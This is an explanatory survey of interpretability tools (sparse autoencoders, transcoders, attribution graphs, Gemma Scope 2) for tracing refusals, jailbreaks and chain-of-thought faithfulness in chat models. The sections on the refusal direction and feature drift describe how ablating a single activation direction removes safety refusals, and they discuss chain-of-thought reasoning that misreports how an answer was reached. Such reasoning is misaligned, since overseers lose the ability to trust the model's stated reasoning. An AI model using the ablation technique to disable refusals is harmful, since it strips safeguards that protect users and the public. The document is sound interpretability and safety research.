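# Tracing refusals, jailbreaks and chain-of-thought faithfulness in chat models with feature-level interpretability tools

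## Chat models, features and the tools that trace them

Feature-level interpretability is a group of methods for studying how a neural network produces an output. The methods split the network's internal activity into thousands or millions of parts, called features, and trace how these lead to the output. Many features seem to correspond to something a person can name, such as a place, a programming language or a dangerous request. The methods belong to a wider field, mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

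Researchers have applied these methods to chat models, the language models behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, to explain behaviour that the models' output leaves unexplained. A chat model refuses some requests, often giving little reason. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, can succeed where a plainer wording of the same request fails. Many chat models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before the final answer, but this reasoning may not describe how the model reached that answer.

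### How a chat model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Each run is called a forward pass, so an answer of three hundred tokens takes three hundred forward passes.

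The models in question are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the last word of a question can pick up something from the first. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then processes the information at each position separately, through a large collection of neurons. In the notation of Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, slightly simplified, layer ℓ does the following:

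$$x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} = x^{\ell} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{\ell,h}(x^{\ell}), \qquad x^{\ell+1} = x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell} + \text{MLP}^{\ell}(x_{\text{mid}}^{\ell})$$

Here *h* runs over the attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention part of a layer. The most important feature of these equations is that each part only adds to the stream. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier parts added, so we can ask how much each contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

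A base model is pretrained on a large body of text and continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further on instructions and dialogue, in a fixed format that marks where the user's message stops and the assistant's reply starts, to produce an instruction-tuned model. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), this further training aims to make the model help with innocuous requests and refuse dangerous ones. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models already refuse some harmful instructions, so the further training extends and reshapes a behaviour that was partly present.

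### From neurons to features

Single neurons are a poor place to look for meaning inside a model, because one neuron can be active on unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and an observer learns almost nothing from knowing that one is active.

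The usual explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, set out the standard toy model, in which a hidden vector *h* is a sum of feature directions *w*, each scaled by the value *f* of its feature:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\, w_i$$

A space of *m* dimensions can hold at most *m* mutually perpendicular directions. If the number of features *d* is larger than *m*, some directions must overlap, and reading off one feature then picks up a little of the others. This interference does limited damage as long as features are rare, because two overlapping features are seldom active together. Shi and colleagues consider the extreme case of two features that share a single dimension. Any linear readout loses at least half the variance of each, but a readout with a simple threshold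 recovers both almost perfectly as the features become rarer. All the tools below depend on features being rare and on using a threshold.

Neurons can be polysemantic because of superposition, or because the feature directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. In both cases, the remedy is to look for directions in activation space rather than at individual neurons. A feature, as the term is used in this field, is a direction of this kind that a trained tool has found. It is active on few inputs and often matches a concept with a name. Some papers call it a "latent" instead.

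The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In an early demonstration, Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a collection of such tools for Google's open Gemma 3 models that includes versions trained on chat data, define the SAE by two equations:

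$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first is the encoder. It takes the activation vector *x* and computes one number per feature, the feature's activation; there are many more features than entries in *x*. The function σ keeps most of these numbers at zero. In the version called JumpReLU, each feature has its own learned threshold, and a value below the threshold becomes zero while a value above it passes through unchanged. The second equation is the decoder. Each feature owns one column of the decoder matrix, which is its direction, and the reconstruction of *x* is the sum of those directions weighted by the activations, plus a constant. Training minimises

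$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term measures the error of the reconstruction and the second counts the active features. A larger λ buys a shorter list of features at the price of a worse copy. (Early SAEs penalised the sum of the activations in place of their number.)

This loss has no term for what a feature means. Researchers assign meanings afterwards by collecting the passages of text on which a feature is most active and looking for what they share. Shi and colleagues caution that the network may not use a feature just because it is easy to describe. They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained SAEs on several common tests. A clear label is therefore weak evidence, and making stronger claims requires intervening on the feature and measuring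 what changes.

There is a second limitation. An SAE takes apart the state of a network at one place, and leaves open how that state turns into the next one. Between two states lies an MLP with its many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky and colleagues proposed to get around this with the transcoder, a relative of the SAE that reproduces the output of an MLP layer from its input:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

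$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TC}} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and the last term is the sum of the activations. A transcoder differs from an SAE only in its target, because it learns to imitate the MLP's computation instead of copying its own input. This lets researchers calculate the strength of a connection between two features from the weights alone. In a hypothetical example from Dunefsky and colleagues, an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a feature after the MLP. With SAEs, researchers can't tell from that result whether a feature for English surnames would do the same in another sentence, but with transcoders they can compute both connections directly.

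The imitation does not seem to make features harder to interpret. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, the researchers judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. Fifty features of each kind are too few to show that transcoders are better, but enough to make a large loss of interpretability unlikely.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic model on which much of the published tracing work rests, has been the subject of a further variant. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

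$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLT}} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The vector *y* is the true MLP output at a layer, ŷ is the reconstruction, and *c* is a constant the researchers set. Tanh levels off, so a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty roughly tracks the number of active features.

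CLT features can write to many layers because models often repeat the same features from one layer to the next. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The CLT folded the chain into features at the first layer. This makes the explanation much shorter, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model really does build up its answer through a mutually reinforcing chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features, the CLT hides that chain.

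Their largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of which are active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 per cent. A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on activations from several layers or models, which makes it useful for comparing them.

| Tool | What it reads | What it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place in the model | The same activations |
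| Transcoder | The input of one MLP layer | The output of that MLP layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder | The residual stream, with each feature reading at one layer | The MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones |
| Crosscoder | Activations from several layers or models | The same activations, jointly |

### Building an attribution graph

An explanation needs the connections between active features as well as a list of them. An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others and the output token, and by how much. Ameisen and colleagues build the graph in stages.

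The researchers first replace the model's MLPs with the CLT. The resulting replacement model computes with features instead of neurons, but it only roughly matches the original. For an 18-layer research model, the replacement model with the largest CLT gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50 per cent of a test set, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were too easy for it. Because the two models disagree so often, it is hard to use the replacement model to explain a particular answer.

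So for each prompt they make a corrected version, called the local replacement model. At every layer and token position, they measure the gap between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed quantity. This gap appears in the graph as an error node, which counts towards the sum but can't be interpreted. They also freeze the attention patterns (which positions attended to which) and the scaling factors that normalise the residual stream at their values from the original run. These corrections force the local replacement model to give exactly the original's output on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the features reproduce the model's computation accurately.

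Both corrections leave parts of the computation unexplained. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues give a severe example, in which Haiku refused a harmful request written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal-related features got their input. Because attention is frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it.

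What remains is linear, and this makes the edges easy to compute. The edge from a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where *a* is the activation of the source on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection. In the simplest case *w* is the product (the dot product, to be exact) of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. It measures how well what one feature writes matches what the other responds to.

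In an example with invented numbers, a Dallas feature has an activation of 2.0, and the product of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of a Texas feature is 0.4. The edge between them is 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8. All other edges into the Texas feature add up to 0.3 and its threshold is 0.5, so the total input of 1.1 makes it active. Removing the Dallas feature lowers the total to 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the graph predicts that the Texas feature becomes inactive. In a real CLT, the 0.4 would be a sum over all the layers that the source writes to before the target reads, including routes through the frozen attention heads.

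Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next stage is pruning. The method scores each node by its influence on the output along all possible paths. It takes the absolute size of every edge, rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to one, and collects them in a matrix *A*. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and the total over paths of every length is

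$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The researchers then keep the nodes that together account for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. This removes roughly nine in ten nodes and cuts the number of edges by a factor of about 500. The cut-off is arbitrary, as Ameisen and colleagues say, and the remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes.

In the last stage, people manually sort features that play the same role on a given prompt into groups called supernodes. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, for instance, three separate features responded to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for that prompt. The clean diagrams in published case studies show supernodes, so they reflect a good deal of human judgement.

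Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error. The replacement score is the share of influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. The completeness score is less strict and gives partial credit for nodes whose inputs are mostly features. For one prompt on the 18-layer model, the CLT graph scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while ordinary transcoders of the same total size scored 0.37 and 0.78.

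Researchers can now produce such graphs without access to a company's private models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that generates them for popular open-weights models, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. *CLT-Forge* (2026) describes another open library and reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on the small models GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Training a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B took 17 hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

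### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Whether it also describes the original is an empirical matter, and the way to find out is to interfere. Ablation removes or reduces a feature or direction; steering adds to it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) gives the recipe for a transcoder feature in one line. Change the feature's activation, so that the list of activations *z* becomes *z′*, and add

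$$W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

to the MLP's output while the original model runs. Everything else in the original stays as it is. If the graph is right, features downstream of the altered one should change, features on other branches should not, and the output should shift in a direction that the graph predicts.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the logic on a harmless question. Haiku correctly answered "Austin" when given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed two routes to this answer. One ran from Dallas features to Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", and the other ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital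 hardly changed, and the model produced other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found on a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the more persuasive of the two experiments. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from outputting "Austin", but it is hard to see why swapping in a California feature would produce "Sacramento" unless the model uses the state to retrieve the capital.

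Some of the evidence from interventions is weaker than it looks, however. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on the next is close to guaranteed, because the experiment injects the same vectors that the researchers used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point this out and conclude that the informative effects are those at the second and third steps and in the output. They also report that setting a feature to zero often changes little, so they have to set it to a negative multiple of its original value, and that they typically intervene at the layer that gives the largest effect. Being free to choose the strength and layer of an intervention makes it easier to find confirmation.

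Their broader measurements are more mixed than the case studies. Over 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When they perturbed the local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the two responses pointed in similar directions one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The responses diverged over later layers, so short paths through a graph deserve more confidence than long ones.

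Ameisen and colleagues use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for the degree to which a tool's account matches what the original model does. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a transcoder may be clear and accurate but still rely on shortcuts or memorised patterns of its own. One proposed remedy is to penalise the tool during training when small changes in the input affect its output differently from the original model's.

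*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes the objection further. It argues that matching outputs is a test of behaviour, so two mechanisms that give the same outputs on every test count as equally faithful, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. This seems right as an objection to the 50 per cent figure, or to any reconstruction score. It is a weaker objection to interventions in the original model, but it still partly applies, because the features that researchers manipulate there belong to the transcoder. The Sacramento result shows that the original model responds to the injected vectors as it would to information about a state. The experiment does not settle whether the original model keeps that information in units that resemble the CLT's features.

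Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published cases as successes that capture a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A convincing graph therefore establishes that a mechanism exists on a particular prompt, but not how common it is.

### The refusal direction and what it leaves open

Before anyone had published an attribution graph of a refusal, researchers had a much simpler handle on the behaviour. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests:

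$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Finding a refusal direction requires no dictionary of features, only two sets of requests that a person has sorted in advance. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controlled refusal across 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing it stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga. Later work, such as *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), has found that more than one direction is involved.

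The refusal direction also depends on how developers trained the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* found that a direction taken from a base model has only a limited effect on refusals in its instruction-tuned successor. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three training objectives on each of three open models and found that each objective produced a direction that differed from the base model's and from those produced by the other two objectives. Findings about refusal in one chat model are therefore a poor guide to the details in another.

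Intervening on the refusal direction changes whether a model refuses, but the direction explains little about why the model refuses a particular request. Explaining that requires tracing the earlier steps, including which words in the prompt activated which features, what those features represented, and how their activity led to the opening words of a refusal. A good explanation would also cover why a similar but innocent request gets through.

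Explaining a jailbreak requires a comparison, because the event to explain is a refusal that didn't happen. The features for a harmful request may never have become active, or they may have been active while something else outweighed them or broke their link to refusal. These possibilities need different fixes, but the model's compliant answer looks the same in each case. Attribution graphs show only active features by default, which limits their use here. In their work on hallucination, Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing pairs of prompts, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity, and focusing on features active on at least one prompt in each pair. They expect this strategy to be important in many other analyses. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to detect a property such as harmful intent, can also help distinguish these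 possibilities. It shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it.

Chain-of-thought faithfulness is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Suppose a model responding to the Dallas question writes that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, then answers "Austin". Since the written reasoning is part of the input for the answer, the model may well have taken "Texas" from it and looked up the capital, in which case the reasoning is faithful. Or the model may have used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, and would have given the same answer whatever it had written in between. The transcript doesn't show which of these happened, but an attribution graph for the token "Austin" might.

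In this literature, "faithfulness" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Chain-of-thought faithfulness is how accurately the text a model writes reflects its computation, while mechanistic faithfulness is how accurately a researcher's tool reflects that computation. A graph with high mechanistic faithfulness can expose a chain of thought as unfaithful, which is one of the main reasons for building such graphs. But an unfaithful graph can also make a faithful chain of thought look as if it were made up afterward. For example, this will happen if the transcoder has learned a shortcut from Dallas to Austin but the original model goes through Texas.

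## Gemma Scope 2: tools trained on chat data

In December 2025, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for the open Gemma 3 models. In the announcement, DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team wrote that the tools for the chat versions of Gemma 3 can be used to analyse complex behaviours such as jailbreaks, refusal mechanisms and chain-of-thought faithfulness. The team believes Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI lab. Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters, compared with 27 billion parameters in the largest Gemma 3 model.

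### What DeepMind released

Gemma 3 comes in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a pretrained and an instruction-tuned version. Gemma Scope 2 provides all ten models with SAEs at three places in every layer (the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP) and a transcoder for every MLP. For four layers per model, spread between 25 and 85 per cent of the way through, it offers more dictionary sizes, up to a million features for the residual stream.

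| Tool | Gemma 3 sizes | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| SAEs | All five | Every layer, at three places |
| Transcoders | All five | Every layer |
| Crosscoders | All five | Four layers, jointly |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 270M and 1B only | All layers, jointly |

The three larger sizes have no CLTs (last row) because they would need too many parameters. A CLT has decoder weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the parameters. Anyone who wants an attribution graph for these sizes has to build it from ordinary transcoders. The crosscoders can't replace them, because they reproduce activations and leave out the MLP computation that a graph has to trace. They also span layers within a single model, so the release has no crosscoder that compares a base model with its chat version.

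DeepMind made the chat tools by fine-tuning the finished tools for the pretrained model on chat data, according to the technical paper by McDougall and colleagues. The user prompts came from two open collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the Gemma models generated the replies. The fine-tuning data therefore include each model's own replies, presumably with some refusals among them, since LMSYS-Chat-1M records what real users typed into chatbots.

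Starting from the pretrained tools makes training faster and more stable, and lets researchers compare a chat SAE directly with the pretrained SAE it came from. However, fine-tuning has to repurpose existing features to represent concepts that matter only in dialogue, and a short run may do this incompletely. McDougall and colleagues do not report how many features changed their meaning.

### Matryoshka training, skip connections and smaller graphs

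DeepMind trained the SAEs with Matryoshka training, a technique that addresses a flaw called feature absorption. Suppose an SAE has a general feature for dangerous requests and a narrower one for requests about weapons. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are, so the SAE may learn to leave the general feature inactive whenever the weapons feature is active, and to include the general direction in the weapons feature instead. Someone who looked only at the general feature would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented a weapons request as dangerous.

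Matryoshka training orders the dictionary and requires the first part of it to work without the rest. In its general form, the reconstruction term becomes a sum over several dictionary sizes *m*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features alone. A general feature near the start can't leave gaps for later features to fill, because the shorter reconstructions would suffer. As one would expect, McDougall and colleagues found that early features in their SAEs for the pretrained 1B model are active more often than later ones. They leave it open whether the technique also cures feature splitting, where one broad feature in a small SAE breaks up into several finer ones in a larger SAE.

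For the transcoders, the main change is an affine skip connection, a learned linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and a transcoder without a skip term has to use features just to pass information along. Adding the skip term lets the features represent the nonlinear part. McDougall and colleagues report that this lowers reconstruction error for the same number of active features, in both CLTs and ordinary transcoders.

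CLTs make attribution graphs smaller by merging repeated features into one, as with the Copenhagen features. Skip connections also make them smaller, by handling computation that would otherwise need features. McDougall and colleagues tested both on the 1B chat model with a single prompt, which contained an organisation's name and the first part of its acronym. The CLT graph needed fewer features than the transcoder graph to account for any given share of the influence on the output, and skip connections reduced the number further in both.

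A smaller graph is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. The folding can hide steps the model takes, and skip connections could do something similar. If a model turned "this is dangerous" into "refuse" through a roughly linear step inside an MLP, the graph might show that step only as a strong edge, with no feature for it.

### The announcement and the technical paper

The technical paper is much more cautious than the announcement. McDougall and colleagues list open problems that the tools may help with, including how jailbreaks succeed or fail, unfaithful chain of thought, and the more basic question of what happens inside a model when it uses a chain of thought. The paper contains no case study of jailbreaks or unfaithful chain of thought. The release included an interactive demo of safety-relevant features in the 27B chat model, and the announcement shows features that seem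 to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. These examples show that the dictionaries contain features with relevant labels, but they don't explain why a model refuses a request.

McDougall and colleagues also ran most of their evaluations on text like Gemma's pretraining data, which they used instead of chat data unless they state otherwise. They measured the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on 2,048 such passages. To score interpretability, they had a language model write an explanation of a feature and then use it to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. Their breakdown of scores by how often a feature is active uses SAEs for the pretrained 1B model. Of the results shown in figures, only the acronym test is labelled as coming from a chat model.

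This matters because ordinary pretraining text lacks the template tokens that mark the turns of a conversation, and, as the studies below show, much of the activity related to refusal occurs at those tokens. The published evaluations don't show how well the chat SAEs reconstruct Gemma's activations there when it receives a harmful request.

None of this makes the tools bad. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of SAE quality, and they now care more about using SAEs on real problems than about inventing new kinds. This shift came in the same year that DeepMind published negative results on using SAEs to detect harmful prompts. But the announcement is best read as a statement of what the tools are for, so the case for training on chat data has to come from elsewhere.

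### What chat data adds

The most direct evidence comes from *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), which compares two SAEs trained on the same middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Each had about 32,000 features and was trained on 400 million tokens, one on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The researchers put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, so the presence of template tokens doesn't explain the difference between the SAEs.

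Their test was the refusal direction, which gives an SAE something definite to find. They computed it from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then passed the same activations through each SAE and took the difference again. The constant in the decoder cancels, which leaves

$$\hat{r} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{harmless}}\right) d_i$$

where *d* is the direction of each feature and the bracket is the difference between its average activations on the two sets of instructions. The SAE thus breaks the refusal direction down into features, each with a weight. In a good decomposition, a few features with clear meanings carry most of the weight and add up to something close to the true direction.

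The chat-trained SAE approximated the refusal direction far better than the Pile SAE, which needed more than 32 features to beat a single chat-trained one. The chat-trained SAE's two features with the largest weights were active on the template tokens at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal, and the third was active at the end of harmless ones. The Pile SAE's top features were harder to connect to refusal. One was active mostly at the end of the assistant's replies, and another on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

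The Pile SAE did have a feature related to harm, but it tended to be active on dangerous words wherever they appeared. Kissane and colleagues suggest that this is because web text often discusses harmful things but rarely contains instructions to do them, so an SAE with a limited dictionary doesn't learn a feature for those instructions. The Pile SAE didn't clearly separate text that mentions something dangerous from a user's request for something dangerous, a distinction that is central to explaining refusals. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3.5 Haiku were also trained without chat data and contain few refusal features.

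Kissane and colleagues also removed features from the model's activations and measured refusals on 100 harmful instructions. Removing the best chat-trained feature reduced refusals slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself, while removing the best Pile feature had a smaller effect. They looked at some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but did not measure its general abilities or how harmful the answers were.

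They then found that an SAE trained on the base model with chat data recovered the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with general text. The SAE's training data therefore matters more for this purpose than whether it is trained on the base or chat model.

This result is tentative because it comes from one very small model, with one SAE for each combination of model and data. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that SAEs that differed only in their random starting values shared just 30 per cent of their features in one test on Llama 3 8B. The older kind of SAE that Kissane and colleagues used was more stable than newer kinds, and a gap of one feature against 32 is probably too large to be luck, but the individual features are weak evidence. Earlier work on Gemma gives the finding some support. Krzyzanowski found that the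 refusal direction spreads over many features in a 2024 Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which DeepMind had trained on pretraining data.

Gemma Scope 2 follows the advice from this work and also uses the model's own replies, which Kissane and colleagues had left for the future. The obvious next step is to repeat their test on Gemma 3, with the pretrained and chat SAEs for the same layer. The technical paper doesn't report such a test.

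### Base-model tools on chat models

An earlier result by the same group looks at first as if it pointed the other way. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on base models and applied them to the activations of the corresponding chat models. They used two measures. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Loss recovered is the share of the model's predictive performance that survives when the reconstruction replaces the real activations, compared with setting them to zero. The results for the chat version of Mistral-7B were as follows:

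| Text | Measure | SAE trained on the chat model | SAE trained on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text | Explained variance | 69.2% | 60.9% |
| General text | Loss recovered | 99.01% | 98.85% |
| The chat model's replies | Explained variance | 54.4% | 49.7% |
| The chat model's replies | Loss recovered | 97.67% | 97.42% |

The base-model SAE is almost as good by loss recovered but clearly worse by explained variance. Neither SAE was trained on conversational text, and both do much worse on the chat model's replies than on general text. This drop is larger than the gap between the two SAEs.

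However, the transfer failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed an unusual amount during chat training. It also failed on a small group of tokens with extremely large activations, most of them at the start of the text or on line breaks. These make up less than one per cent of tokens, but the errors on them spread, and the researchers had to leave them out of the figures above. Fine-tuning the Mistral SAE on 5 million tokens fixed the problem, compared with the 800 million needed to train an SAE from scratch. DeepMind cites this work as a reason for building its chat tools from the pretrained ones.

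The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. Loss recovered is an average over all tokens, and the refusal direction matters at only a few positions in a few conversations. An SAE can therefore score 98 per cent and still spread that direction over dozens of features. So a good transfer score does not show that a base-model SAE will be useful for studying refusals.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, repeated the transfer test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. Moving a base-model SAE from general text to chat text raised the unexplained variance by about 5 per cent, and moving it from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3 per cent, so the change of text again mattered more than the change of model. The Qwen models lost little in either step, which Galichin and colleagues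 attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data. If the same is true of the older Qwen 1.5, the base model's strong result in the refusal test may be partly due to the chat in its pretraining data.

### Does chat training create new features?

Galichin and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from the transfer results. They argue that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, and adds few new ones. They call this feature drift. To test it, they ran the base and chat models on the same tokens, selected the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens where the two models' activations differed most, and measured the overlap between the sets of active features:

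$$\text{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}} \cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}} \cup F_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The ratio is 1 if the same features are active in both models and 0 if they share no active features. It was between 0.1 and 0.5, so many of the active features differed between the models, although the same SAE still reconstructed the chat model's activations reasonably well.

They then applied the idea to refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Using an SAE trained only on the base model, they picked the 64 features that best separated harmful from harmless requests in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. Removing a direction built from the chat model's list cut the chat model's share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100 per cent to about 10, as much as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of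 a set of harmless requests. A direction built from the base model's list had much weaker effects.

This is good evidence that a base-model dictionary contains enough features to control refusal in a chat model, but weaker evidence that chat training created nothing new. An SAE trained on the base model can only represent the chat model in terms of the base model's features. With 65,000 directions to choose from, some combination will come fairly close to almost any direction, though the combination of 64 features here had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the true refusal direction. The two models also received the requests in different formats, because base models have no chat template, and that alone could change which features are active.

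A crosscoder trained on both models at once avoids the first of these problems, because neither model's features come first. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained one on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, base and chat. Each feature has a single activation but two directions, one for each model:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

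A feature seems to exist only in the chat model if its base direction shrinks to zero while its chat direction stays long. Earlier work used this rule to find "chat-only" features.

Minder and colleagues showed that the rule is often wrong. The original crosscoder's training loss penalises each feature by its activation times the combined length of its two directions. When a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model, the penalty can push the base direction to zero. The crosscoder can also represent the concept by one feature in the chat model and by a combination of others in the base model. In both cases a shared concept looks new to the chat model. The researchers checked each of the 3,176 supposedly chat-only features they had found by measuring how much of the base model's activations it could still explain, and most failed the test.

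Their remedy was BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity. It keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero, so training puts no separate pressure on the length of a direction to shrink towards zero. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the check, and they were easier to interpret. Some were active when a user stated something false, and others when a user asked the model about its feelings. Several concerned refusal and were surprisingly specific, separating cases that a single refusal direction averages over. One was active on a request for harmful instructions but not on a prejudiced remark about a nationality, and another showed the reverse pattern.

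To test whether these features matter, Minder and colleagues added the contributions of selected features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. For the opening tokens of a reply, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50 per cent of the gap between this hybrid and the real chat model, compared with 6 per cent for the less specific half. These are the right tokens to examine for refusals, which usually show in the first few words.

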